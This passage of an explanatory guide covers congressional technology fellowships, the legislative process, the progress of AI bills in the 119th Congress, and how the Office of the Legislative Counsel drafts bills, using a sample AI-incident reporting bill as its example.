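# Learning how Congress works before proposing AI policy

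## What are technologists taught before they start work in Congress?

Congressional technology fellowships place engineers and scientists on staff in the United States Congress, usually for about a year, while an outside organization pays them. Three programs that bring AI specialists to Congress are TechCongress, a nonprofit that works only with Congress; the Horizon Fellowship, which also sends people to federal agencies and think tanks; and the Science & Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which began in 1973. All three train fellows in how government works before they join an office and take up AI or any other subject.

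### How Congress is staffed, and why it borrows experts

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives, with 435 voting members, and the Senate, with 100. Both must pass the same text before a bill can go to the president. Members have little time for policy details and leave much of that work to staff, who come in two main kinds. Personal office staff work for one senator or representative. They answer constituents, prepare the member for votes and cover many subjects, so a single House aide may handle foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology. Committee staff work for the majority or the minority of a committee, the group of members that handles bills on a given set of subjects. They specialize more and do most of the detailed work on their committee's bills. Fellows can join either kind of staff.

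Three nonpartisan support agencies serve both chambers. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) researches questions for members and staff, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost.

In 1972 Congress created a fourth agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to work only on technology. Over 23 years the office produced some 750 reports at the request of committee heads, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved each report. Congress abolished the office, which then cost $22 million a year, in the 1990s during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team to take on the office's mission, and the team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar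 of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

*Building a 21st Century Congress*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, found that Congress receives more advice than it can absorb. The report drew on the views of more than 140 people, including former members, staff, scientists and lobbyists. Offices had too few experienced staff to digest technical material, and much of what they received was biased, too dense or left out what a legislator should do. The people consulted praised fellows as translators and "reality checkers", which is roughly what the job involves, and a fellow costs the host office nothing.

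### Three fellowships compared

TechCongress accepts early- and mid-career technologists and does not expect them to know government. Khan (2026) writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that many arrive without any government experience and that the program aims to give them "a master's in Congress". For its January 2026 class, TechCongress sought up to 20 people, split evenly between Democratic and Republican offices. It paid mid-career fellows $96,750 a year and early-career fellows an annualized $73,500.

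Horizon pays more. Its call for the 2027 class, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), offers fellows $130,000 and those at a new senior level at least $190,000. Junior fellows receive $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. Applicants choose a track (Congress, the executive branch or think tanks), but everyone takes the same training.

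The AAAS program is older and larger, but only 38 of the 148 fellows in its 2025–26 class went to Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). The previous class had 281 fellows, according to AAAS's *Program History*. Six of the 38 belonged to an AI cohort, which AAAS chose from more than 230 candidates (Wood, 2025). From 2026–27 the cohort is called the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, and AAAS seeks nominees from industry as well as universities, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

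The programs also differ in how they prepare people. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes an orientation almost entirely about Congress: legislative process, floor procedure in each chamber, committee jurisdiction, memo writing, and oversight letters and investigations. Fellows then visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies. Horizon teaches how the federal government as a whole works, with practice in memos and policy analysis, and fellows can keep their jobs while they train. AAAS covers all three branches of government in its opening days and spreads the rest of its training over the year. In *Expectations of STPF Staff*, AAAS promises workshops in policy, communications and leadership, and asks each fellow to agree on a written plan for the year with the host office within 45 days of starting.

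| | TechCongress | Horizon (Congress track) | AAAS (Congress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it takes | Technologists with 2–6 years' experience, or with 8 or more | People with about 3 years' experience or a PhD; a senior level for about 12 years or more | Scientists with doctorates; highly experienced engineers with master's degrees |
| Who pays the fellow | TechCongress | Horizon | AAAS, a foundation or a partner scientific society |
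| Opening training | Three weeks in Washington in January | Part-time and remote, January to March, then a weekend in Washington | Early September in Washington |
| Placement | Interviews with offices in the weeks after orientation | Individual matching in April and May | Interviews with offices after orientation |
| Length | About 10 or 12 months, training included | 12 months, with a possible second term | 12 months |

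The AAAS orientation ran from September 2 to 11, 2025, according to AAAS's *2025-2026 Professional Development Calendar* (2025). Some partner societies recruit and pay their own fellows and send them to the orientation. The Biophysical Society's *Congressional Fellowship*, for instance, supports one person a year.

### TechCongress's orientation in January 2026

TechCongress (2026) describes three weeks of training for sixteen fellows who came to Washington in January 2026. In the first exercise, the fellows worked together to map the legislative bodies, universities and civil society groups that deal with technology policy, and the connections between them. Such groups meet congressional staff every day, so a fellow who has drawn the map has a better idea of whom a visitor speaks for and whom to call for the opposing view.

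Next came sessions on the structure of Congress and on committees and their jurisdictions. A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects it controls, and members have far more say over a bill in a committee they sit on. A new fellow therefore has to ask whether their boss can do anything about, say, chip exports or the testing of AI models. The following session covered how a bill becomes law, from introduction through committee and floor to the president. Knowing a bill's stage helps a fellow choose the next task, since a bill that has just been introduced needs cosponsors, while one that a committee is about to amend needs finished wording by a deadline. The week ended with a panel of three former fellows.

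In the second week, B Cavello, who had served with Senator Ron Wyden, walked fellows through an effort on algorithmic accountability, and Lacey Strahm, formerly with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, walked them through one on national data privacy. Fellows then learned about memos, in which an aide summarizes an issue for a member and recommends what to do, and letters, which let a member question or press an agency or a company without needing a vote. They also learned to plan a hearing, the formal meeting at which a committee gathers information, which TechCongress considers among the most essential parts of the orientation. Other sessions covered the customs and hierarchies of personal offices and committees, and the structure of oversight hearings, where a committee examines how agencies or companies behave. Fellows also visited CRS to meet the researchers they would later call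 on.

The last days prepared fellows to find a job. On January 29 they met congressional staff at a launch event on Capitol Hill, and interviews ran through February and March. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* explains that offices follow their own hiring process and don't need TechCongress' approval to make an offer. In AAAS's *Finding the Right Fit*, a former AAAS fellow warns newcomers that "Can you tell us about your research?" is a trick question, and advises them to answer in two sentences and then turn to something the office is working on.

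TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 placements, though 16 fellows began, and does not explain the difference. Ten fellows went to personal offices and five to committees. Alexander Koch joined the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on export controls and semiconductors. Jeremy Yu joined the office of Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, to work on AI and energy, including data centers.

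Bill drafting seems to get less attention. The orientation for the American Political Science Association's (APSA) congressional fellowship includes several full days of instruction from CRS and a session on the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers write bill text. TechCongress lists no session on that office, though its classes on the legislative process may well mention it.

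### What fellows used, and what they lacked

David Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018) is a detailed study of how fellows learn the work, done when TechCongress had placed only three classes. Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staff who had supervised them (four Democrats and three Republicans). Five of the fellows were still serving, and Shorr waited until their third month so that they would have something to report. The study has clear limits because TechCongress's founder helped shape it and it had no comparison group. Shorr also wrote that the project did not probe for weakness as a typical evaluation would. Suggested corrections to the program went into a separate, confidential report.

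Shorr asked the ten fellows which tools they had used. Seven named letters, six had staffed hearings and five cited meetings in the office, where they could test what a company or lobbyist told them. Only two had worked on bills and one on amendments. So in their first year these fellows had more use for the lessons on letters and hearings than for those on how a bill moves through Congress. TechCongress now tells applicants that fellows rarely pass legislation during their term. Knowledge of committees was useful earlier, since seven of the ten host offices had taken a fellow because of the member's committee assignments.

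Interviewees differed on how much preparation helps. One supervisor told Shorr that anything a fellow could learn beforehand or in the first month would "dramatically improve" the year, because fellows have less time for policy while they work out how a Hill office runs. But a fellow who was soon trusted to take meetings alone said, "Ninety-five per cent of the learning is just showing up." His office had taught him nothing deliberately, and at first he probably made more work than he saved. Both views can be right, because a course can shorten the confusing weeks even though fellows have to learn a particular office's habits by working there.

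The fellows mostly lacked judgment about what was practical. One scientist arrived thinking that people in government had grand ideas but couldn't carry them out, and took a while to see that the conversations filling the day were the work, because they were how people gathered competing views before advising a member. A supervisor thought fellows lacked the "ability to apply a political filter", which meant judging whether anyone would notice a proposal and whether it would matter to people back home. A fellow with more policy experience than most credited success on the Hill more to a background in activism than to engineering. Another supervisor thought AAAS fellows had a harder time leaving their research specialty behind and knew less about the basics of government, but this is one person's opinion, formed at least eight years ago.

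This partly supports learning procedure first. The knowledge that helped technologists early on was local and practical, such as which committee their boss sat on and what the office could get done that month. They could learn only some of it from a diagram of the legislative process.

TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* reports that 35 of the 130 fellows it had placed had become full-time congressional staff, including five from the 2025 class. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. For *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, fellows said in interviews that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. The reviewers, who relied partly on these interviews, thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. People who apply for these programs already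 lean toward public service, so these figures don't show how much the training added.

### The dispute over who pays

Outside organizations pay the fellows, so critics question whether the fellows bring their funders' views to Congress. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2023) described critics' fears that fellows from this network would steer Congress toward the long-term risks of AI and away from more immediate rules for technology companies. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*,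 Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it "a conflict of interest" for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

Horizon was the main target. According to the Washington Examiner, it replied that the fellowship serves no policy agenda of its own and that it does not test applicants' ideology. Its announcement for 2027 adds that host organizations fully direct the fellows' work. Horizon also says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, but it does accept foundation money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That year Moskovitz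 also moved a stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

AAAS has faced a similar objection over its corporate donors. It says Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave substantial support to its AI cohort for Congress when the cohort began.

TechCongress requires each fellow to sign a statement that no conflict of interest prevents them from serving, and the statement also covers the finances of partners and dependents. Fellows must follow the House and Senate rules for employees, including limits on gifts and on payment for speeches and articles, and some may have to file financial disclosures. AAAS fellows must follow both AAAS's ethics policy and their host's. A Senate office that takes a fellow must register the fellow with the Ethics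 Committee within 30 days and file again each quarter. According to TechCongress, the rules also forbid offices from contributing to a fellow's stipend, so any stipend must come from an outside payer.

These safeguards cover a fellow's own money and conduct but do little about selection, which is the stronger part of the criticism. A funder can have influence without instructing anyone if its grants help decide which specialists reach Congress and which concerns they bring. A program that does not screen for ideology can still attract applicants who share its donors' concerns. TechCongress's even split between the parties guards against partisan tilt, but not against a view of AI that fellows on both sides might share. Kosar, who regards privately funded fellowships as broadly good, asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could simply hire.

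## How does a bill become law, and where do most AI bills stop?

A bill becomes law when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it or lets it become law without a signature. Most bills, including those on AI, never get a committee vote. In the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027), committees approved some AI bills, which then waited for time on the House floor. Most of the AI proposals with the largest stakes were part of much bigger bills.

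The textbook route has eight steps, and at most of them someone can stop a bill by doing nothing.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A member files the bill, and the parliamentarian refers it to one or more committees | No one |
| Hearing | The committee questions witnesses | The committee chair, who decides whether to hold one |
| Markup | Committee members amend the bill and vote on it | The chair, or a majority of the committee |
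| Report | The committee sends the approved text to the full chamber, usually with a written explanation | Seldom anyone, though the chair can delay the paperwork |
| Floor | The full chamber debates and votes | House: the Speaker, the Rules Committee or a majority. Senate: the majority leader, 41 senators, or a single senator if the bill needs unanimous consent |
| Other chamber | The bill goes through similar steps again | The people who hold the same powers there |
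| One text | Negotiators settle the differences, and both chambers pass the result | Party and committee leaders, or a majority of either chamber |
| President | The president signs or vetoes the bill | The president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override the veto |

### In committee

The committee chair chooses which bills get a hearing or a markup, and most get neither. House members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but a petition needs 218 signatures and rarely succeeds. Some committees also send bills through a subcommittee. Broadband Breakfast's *House Subcommittee Advances Broadband Bills* (2026) describes six telecom bills that passed a House subcommittee on September 1 and still needed a vote by the full Energy and Commerce Committee before going to the floor.

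The House Science Committee's work in June 2026 shows what happens at a markup. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing center, into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee approved it on June 25. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists the amendments. Obernolte offered an amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaces the whole bill and usually carries changes that staff have negotiated since its introduction. Members adopted it by voice vote, along with amendments from two Democrats, Bill Foster and Valerie Foushee. Foushee and Obernolte each offered another amendment and then withdrew it. Members often withdraw amendments this way to put an idea on the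 record and win a promise of further work before the bill reaches the floor.

### On the floor

In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what gets a vote. For a contested bill, the Rules Committee, which the Speaker in effect controls, writes a special rule that sets the length of debate and lists the amendments members may offer. The House votes first on the rule and then on the bill. Each needs only a simple majority, so a united majority party needs no votes from the other side. Bills with broad support can skip the Rules Committee through a procedure called suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, of people without their consent, passed the House this way in April 2025 by 409 to 2.

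The Senate has no equivalent of the special rule. It handles most routine bills by unanimous consent, which means a senator asks that a bill pass and it does unless someone objects. Senators can also warn their leaders of an objection in advance, which is called a hold. In June 2024 Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to the DEFIANCE Act, a bill against AI-made pornography of real people, and stopped it that day despite support in both parties (Axios, 2024). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

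After an objection, the majority leader can try to end debate with a motion called cloture, which needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Republicans hold 53 seats in the 119th Congress, so they need seven Democrats to reach 60. The vote normally comes two days after the leader files the motion, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. The leader may have to do this once to take up the bill and again to finish it. A single bill can take a week or more of floor time, which leaders rarely give to a modest AI bill even when it has 60 supporters.

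If the chambers pass different versions, they can appoint a conference committee to reconcile them or send amended texts back and forth. Often committee leaders negotiate in private and bring both chambers a finished text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law if Congress is still in session, as happened in July 2026 with a housing bill that President Trump refused to sign, according to CBS News' *Bipartisan housing bill automatically becomes law after Trump refuses to sign it*. If Congress has adjourned and so prevented the bill's return, the unsigned bill dies, which can matter for bills passed in the last days of December.

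### How many AI bills have got through?

The House numbers its bills roughly in order of introduction, and by June 2026 the numbers had gone above 9,300. The number of AI bills depends on whether one includes those that mention AI only once. In mid-September, Bullis (2026) put the number across both chambers at "dozens" in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

Far fewer AI bills got out of committee. Eleven did so in the summer of 2026, and none of them had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*). The Science Committee's markup of ten bills probably accounts for most of them. On September 16 the House passed a related bill on the electricity costs of AI data centers. Santaliz (2026) called it a tangible response to an issue in the coming elections, in *House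 votes to curb AI data center costs*. By September 18 the House had gone home early, and it did not plan to return until after the November election (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went Home Early*). None of the eleven appears to have had a floor vote since.

By early 2026, only one stand-alone AI bill had become law, according to *AI Regulation*, a page on the advocacy site Legisletter. Trump signed that bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in May 2025. In January 2026, the Senate also passed a new version of the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue for up to $250,000. Legisletter's count understates what Congress has done because it leaves out AI provisions in larger laws. For example, the defense act for fiscal 2026 allowed the government to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

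### Defense, spending and budget bills

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy, every year for more than half a century. Members therefore try to attach bills to it that would never get floor time on their own. Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) lists several such bills in the fiscal 2026 act, including one on developing emerging technologies jointly with Taiwan. The attached bills don't have to concern defense. In July 2026, for example, the House attached the SAVE America Act, a bill on voter eligibility, to its fiscal 2027 version, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

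An authorization such as the CAISI bill can give an agency duties and permit spending, but the agency cannot spend money until an appropriations bill provides it. Appropriators can also forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity, which can stop a policy without repealing it. In January 2026, lawmakers advanced a spending package that largely rejected the administration's proposed deep cuts to science and technology (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

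Congress often misses its spending deadline. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but the Senate's defense spending bill was still a committee draft on November 15, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) shows. When Congress is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's funding and generally doesn't allow new programs to start. Fiscal 2025 was the first year the military spent entirely under one, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

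Budget reconciliation is the main way around the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs certain committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The committees write their portions, and the Budget Committees combine them into one bill. The Senate limits debate on it to 20 hours and passes it by simple majority.

In return, a reconciliation bill has to focus on the budget. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. The presiding officer rules on the challenge with advice from the parliamentarian, and a provision that breaks the rule is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

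### The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans used reconciliation for a large tax and spending bill. In its portion of the bill, the House Energy and Commerce Committee included a clause that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast described the provision as "tucked into" a sweeping markup, and Democrats called it a "giant gift to Big Tech". The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there.

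A flat ban on state AI laws would have had almost no effect on the federal budget, so it was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it so that states that regulated AI would lose access to federal broadband funds. The parliamentarian accepted that approach but later pressed for narrower wording, and the condition ended up covering only a new $500 million fund.

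The rewrite dealt with the budget rule but did not win over enough senators. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that the clause would override state protections for children and for musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and add exemptions, but she abandoned the deal the next day. Before the Senate passes a reconciliation bill, it holds a long series of votes on amendments, and any senator can force one. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1, with Cruz in the majority, for Blackburn's amendment to remove the clause, and then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50.

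Supporters of the ban soon tried to add it to the NDAA. In late November, Bloomberg Government's *AI Rules, China Exports, Youth Safety Lead Year-End Tech Agenda* (2025) listed overriding state AI laws among the issues facing Congress in December. AI Now Institute, a research group that opposed the ban, urged legislators to keep speaking out against it. Negotiators left it out of the defense bill, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters still needed Congress to act. In June 2026, a bipartisan House proposal revived the idea with a three-year limit (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

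### Chip exports in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House passed it on July 22. The House text would bar the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese-made silicon carbide chips. In mid-October, the Senate version had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). That month the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sent its requests in a *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services committees, who lead the negotiations over the final text.

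Pressure to add export controls grew in November. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in existing law to publish the government's records of chip licenses for China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

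Lawmakers sought to add three bills, which Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
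- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, opposed the additions in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), arguing for a defense bill that would not harm the American AI chip industry. But on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the three bills, and Faisal reported that his was the last approval they needed. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text. Both chambers still have to pass it, and the provisions could change before they do.

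### Is the textbook route a poor guide?

These cases support a serious objection to teaching newcomers the textbook route. Someone who had memorized its eight steps would have predicted little of what happened. Eleven AI bills followed the route through committee and then stalled. The ban on state laws passed the House within weeks as one clause of a huge tax bill and received little separate scrutiny. Leaders assemble the final defense bill in private, and most members can then only vote yes or no on the whole bill.

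Defenders of the textbook account reply that committee leaders still negotiate what goes into the packages, and the chip bills are good evidence of this. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, but they still needed Scott, whose committee handles export controls in the Senate. He had not signaled support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, so that companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. A specialist on committee staff can help with technical details of this kind.

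A proposal can still fail with a committee chair's support. Cruz wrote the Senate's version of the state-law ban, but it failed on the Senate floor. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied successfully to keep another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defense bill. The textbook account is therefore a weak guide to the order of events. It better explains whose consent a proposal needs, but it leaves out the White House's influence before a bill reaches the president's desk.

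### What ends on January 3, 2027

When a Congress ends, every bill that has not become law dies, except those already awaiting the president's decision. A member can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and a new committee referral, and earlier committee and floor votes no longer count. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in July 2024, a month after Lummis's objection, but the House never voted on it, and it died in January 2025. The version the Senate passed in 2026 will die too unless the House passes it before this Congress ends. The same deadline applies to the eleven AI bills from the summer and to the defense bill, which is one reason so much gets settled in December.

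Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues' November roundup. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker, and Senate Democrats have kept Chuck Schumer as their leader. The majority party chairs every committee and gets most of the committee staff, so some fellows and aides who now work for a majority will be in the minority.

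The party's senior member on a committee usually takes over as chair. That would put Zoe Lofgren in line for House Science, Adam Smith for House Armed Services, Jack Reed for Senate Armed Services and Elizabeth Warren for Senate Banking, though the party has not yet formalized these changes. Warren supports all three chip bills. Jeffries has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdictions.

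New committee chairs can investigate without passing a law. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects Democrats' plans for inquiries into AI companies, chip exports and data centers, which they will be able to back with subpoenas. The Democrats' win also upset Republican plans to override state AI laws (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*), but passing their own legislation will be harder, because they will need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that new AI rules must also survive a veto from a president who favors light regulation. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11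 Republican senators.

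## How does a policy idea become the text of a bill?

A policy idea usually becomes bill text when a congressional aide explains it to a lawyer in the House or Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel. The lawyer asks about cases the aide hasn't considered and turns the answers into legal language. Almost every bill goes through these offices, though nobody in Congress has to use them. Bills don't have to follow a set form either, according to Shobe (2014), in *Intertemporal Statutory Interpretation and the Evolution of Legislative Drafting*.

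### The Offices of the Legislative Counsel

Professional drafting in Congress began in 1916, when Columbia University offered the House tax committee the services of a law professor, Middleton Beaman, as an experiment, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *About*. Congress made the arrangement permanent. It gave each chamber its own branch because House members feared that the Senate would dominate a shared one. The House office had 73 attorneys in April 2025, according to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke 2025), and the Senate office had 34 in 2018, according to *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (Cross and Gluck). Most attorneys specialize in a few areas of law.

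Both offices serve members, committees and their staff, whatever their party, and take no position on policy. The head of the House office testified in 2014 that it won't write a letter or memo that defends or promotes a proposal (the statement is reprinted in the Budget Counsel Reference Directory's *House Office of Legislative Counsel*). The lawyers also keep their clients' requests confidential, so a drafter who knows that two members want nearly the same bill can't tell either of them and has to draft each bill separately.

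Neither office takes requests from the public. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel tells people with ideas for legislation to contact their representative. Its drafters meet lobbyists only when a congressional aide is present, but many first meetings include a lobbyist, in person or by phone. So an engineer who has persuaded a member's office can still explain the technical points to the drafter.

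### From first request to introduced text

A drafting request can be a phone call, a list of bullet points or a full draft from a lobbyist. The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Requesting Assistance* recommends a clear statement of the problem and the policy, the name of an aide who can answer questions, and a reasonable deadline. The attorney then usually asks for a meeting. House drafters told Shobe that this meeting matters most, because the work drags on if they misunderstand the purpose or scope. They also use the meeting to explain existing law, which aides in personal offices often don't know well.

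The attorney writes a draft, and the aide checks it against what the member wants. They may exchange several versions. Staff can also ask the affected agency for technical comments. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), some agencies return a copy of existing law marked up to show what the bill would change. Once satisfied with the text, the member introduces the bill.

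The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel gives new bills the lowest priority, after bills in conference, amendments on the floor, and amendments in committee, in that order, according to its *Office Policies*. Amendments to a big bill can therefore delay many small bills. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the fiscal 2025 defense bill with the House Rules Committee alone.

The House office is also receiving more requests for legislation. In the first 60 days of the 119th Congress it received 5,623, about 77 for each attorney and 72 percent more than in the same period two years earlier. In the previous Congress it drafted 30,494 bills, nearly three for every one that members introduced. Hiring more attorneys helps only slowly because they need training. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), the office described a two-year apprenticeship in which two senior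 attorneys typically train each newcomer. The senior attorneys also have to handle the backlog. Burke reported that 56 percent of the attorneys had less than ten years' service, up from 40 percent in 2018.

### The drafting questions, applied to AI incidents

Suppose an aide sends this typically vague request: "The senator wants the biggest AI companies to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong." The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026, revised in June) sets out the questions drafters use to turn such a request into a bill.

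The first question is whether a law is needed at all. Existing law may already cover the problem, or an agency may be able to act under its current powers. If members only want to express a view, a nonbinding resolution is enough. Drafters often raise this point, but they don't always persuade members. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, drafters told staff that other laws already barred offshore drilling regulators from taking gifts from the industry, but members still introduced a bill to ban them. The case for a law is stronger for AI incidents, because the government can ask companies for reports but needs a statute to impose a general duty to report, with penalties.

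The remaining questions cover scope, administration, enforcement, timing and existing law. The right-hand column below is a specification that would fit on one page.

| Question | What the drafter would ask | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: models | Which models are the most capable? Do unreleased ones count? | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, released or not, plus models of similar capability that the Secretary of Commerce designates |
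| Scope: companies | Does the duty fall on the company that trained the model, or also on its customers? | Only the company that trained it, including a foreign company that offers it in the United States |
| Scope: incidents | What is "serious"? Do near misses count? | A death or serious injury that the model caused; theft of the model; the model's entry into an outside computer system without permission. Near misses don't count |
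| Administration | Who receives the reports, and who can see them? | The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST. The Secretary may share reports with other agencies but may not publish trade secrets |
| Enforcement | What happens to a company that stays silent? | A civil penalty of up to $1 million for each unreported incident; no criminal penalty |
| Timing | How fast must companies report, and when does the duty begin? | A first report within 72 hours of discovery and a full one within 30 days. The duty begins 180 days after enactment; the Secretary publishes a form before then |
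| Existing law | What about other reporting laws? | State laws stay in force. A company may submit a copy of a report it made to another federal agency |
| Money | How much may the program cost? | Up to $10 million a year for fiscal 2028 through 2032 |

The drafter will leave several answers to the senator because they are political choices. For example, California already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, so the senator must decide whether a federal duty should replace that requirement or add to it. The choice of agency also helps determine which committee gets the bill. The specification names the Secretary of Commerce because CAISI, the obvious recipient of the reports, doesn't yet exist in statute.

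The definition of a covered model is the hardest part. A threshold based on training computation tells a company early on whether the law applies to it, but computation is only a rough proxy for capability. As training methods improve, a model below the line can match older ones above it. A threshold based on test results is closer to the actual concern, but someone has to choose the tests, and a company may not know that the law covers it until it has run them. The specification therefore combines a fixed number with a power to add models:

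> The term "covered model" means an artificial intelligence model that—
> (A) a developer trained using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including operations used to modify the model after its initial training; or
> (B) the Secretary designates by rule as having capabilities comparable to those of a model described in subparagraph (A).

The bill has to grant that power explicitly. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Stockwell (2026) warns in *FY2027 Appropriations Priorities* that agencies can no longer rely on powers that vague wording only implies. If the bill covered "advanced models" without defining the term, a court could reject the Secretary's reading of it.

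Drafters look for missing definitions and exceptions. Nebraska once let parents leave a "child" at a hospital without being prosecuted. Legislators meant newborns but didn't define the word, and parents from around the country left children of all ages there, including teenagers. When Congress wanted to penalize imports of dog and cat fur, House attorneys realized that the ban would also apply to a family bringing home a dead pet, and the law now exempts deceased pets, including those preserved by taxidermy.

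### Wording that changes the law

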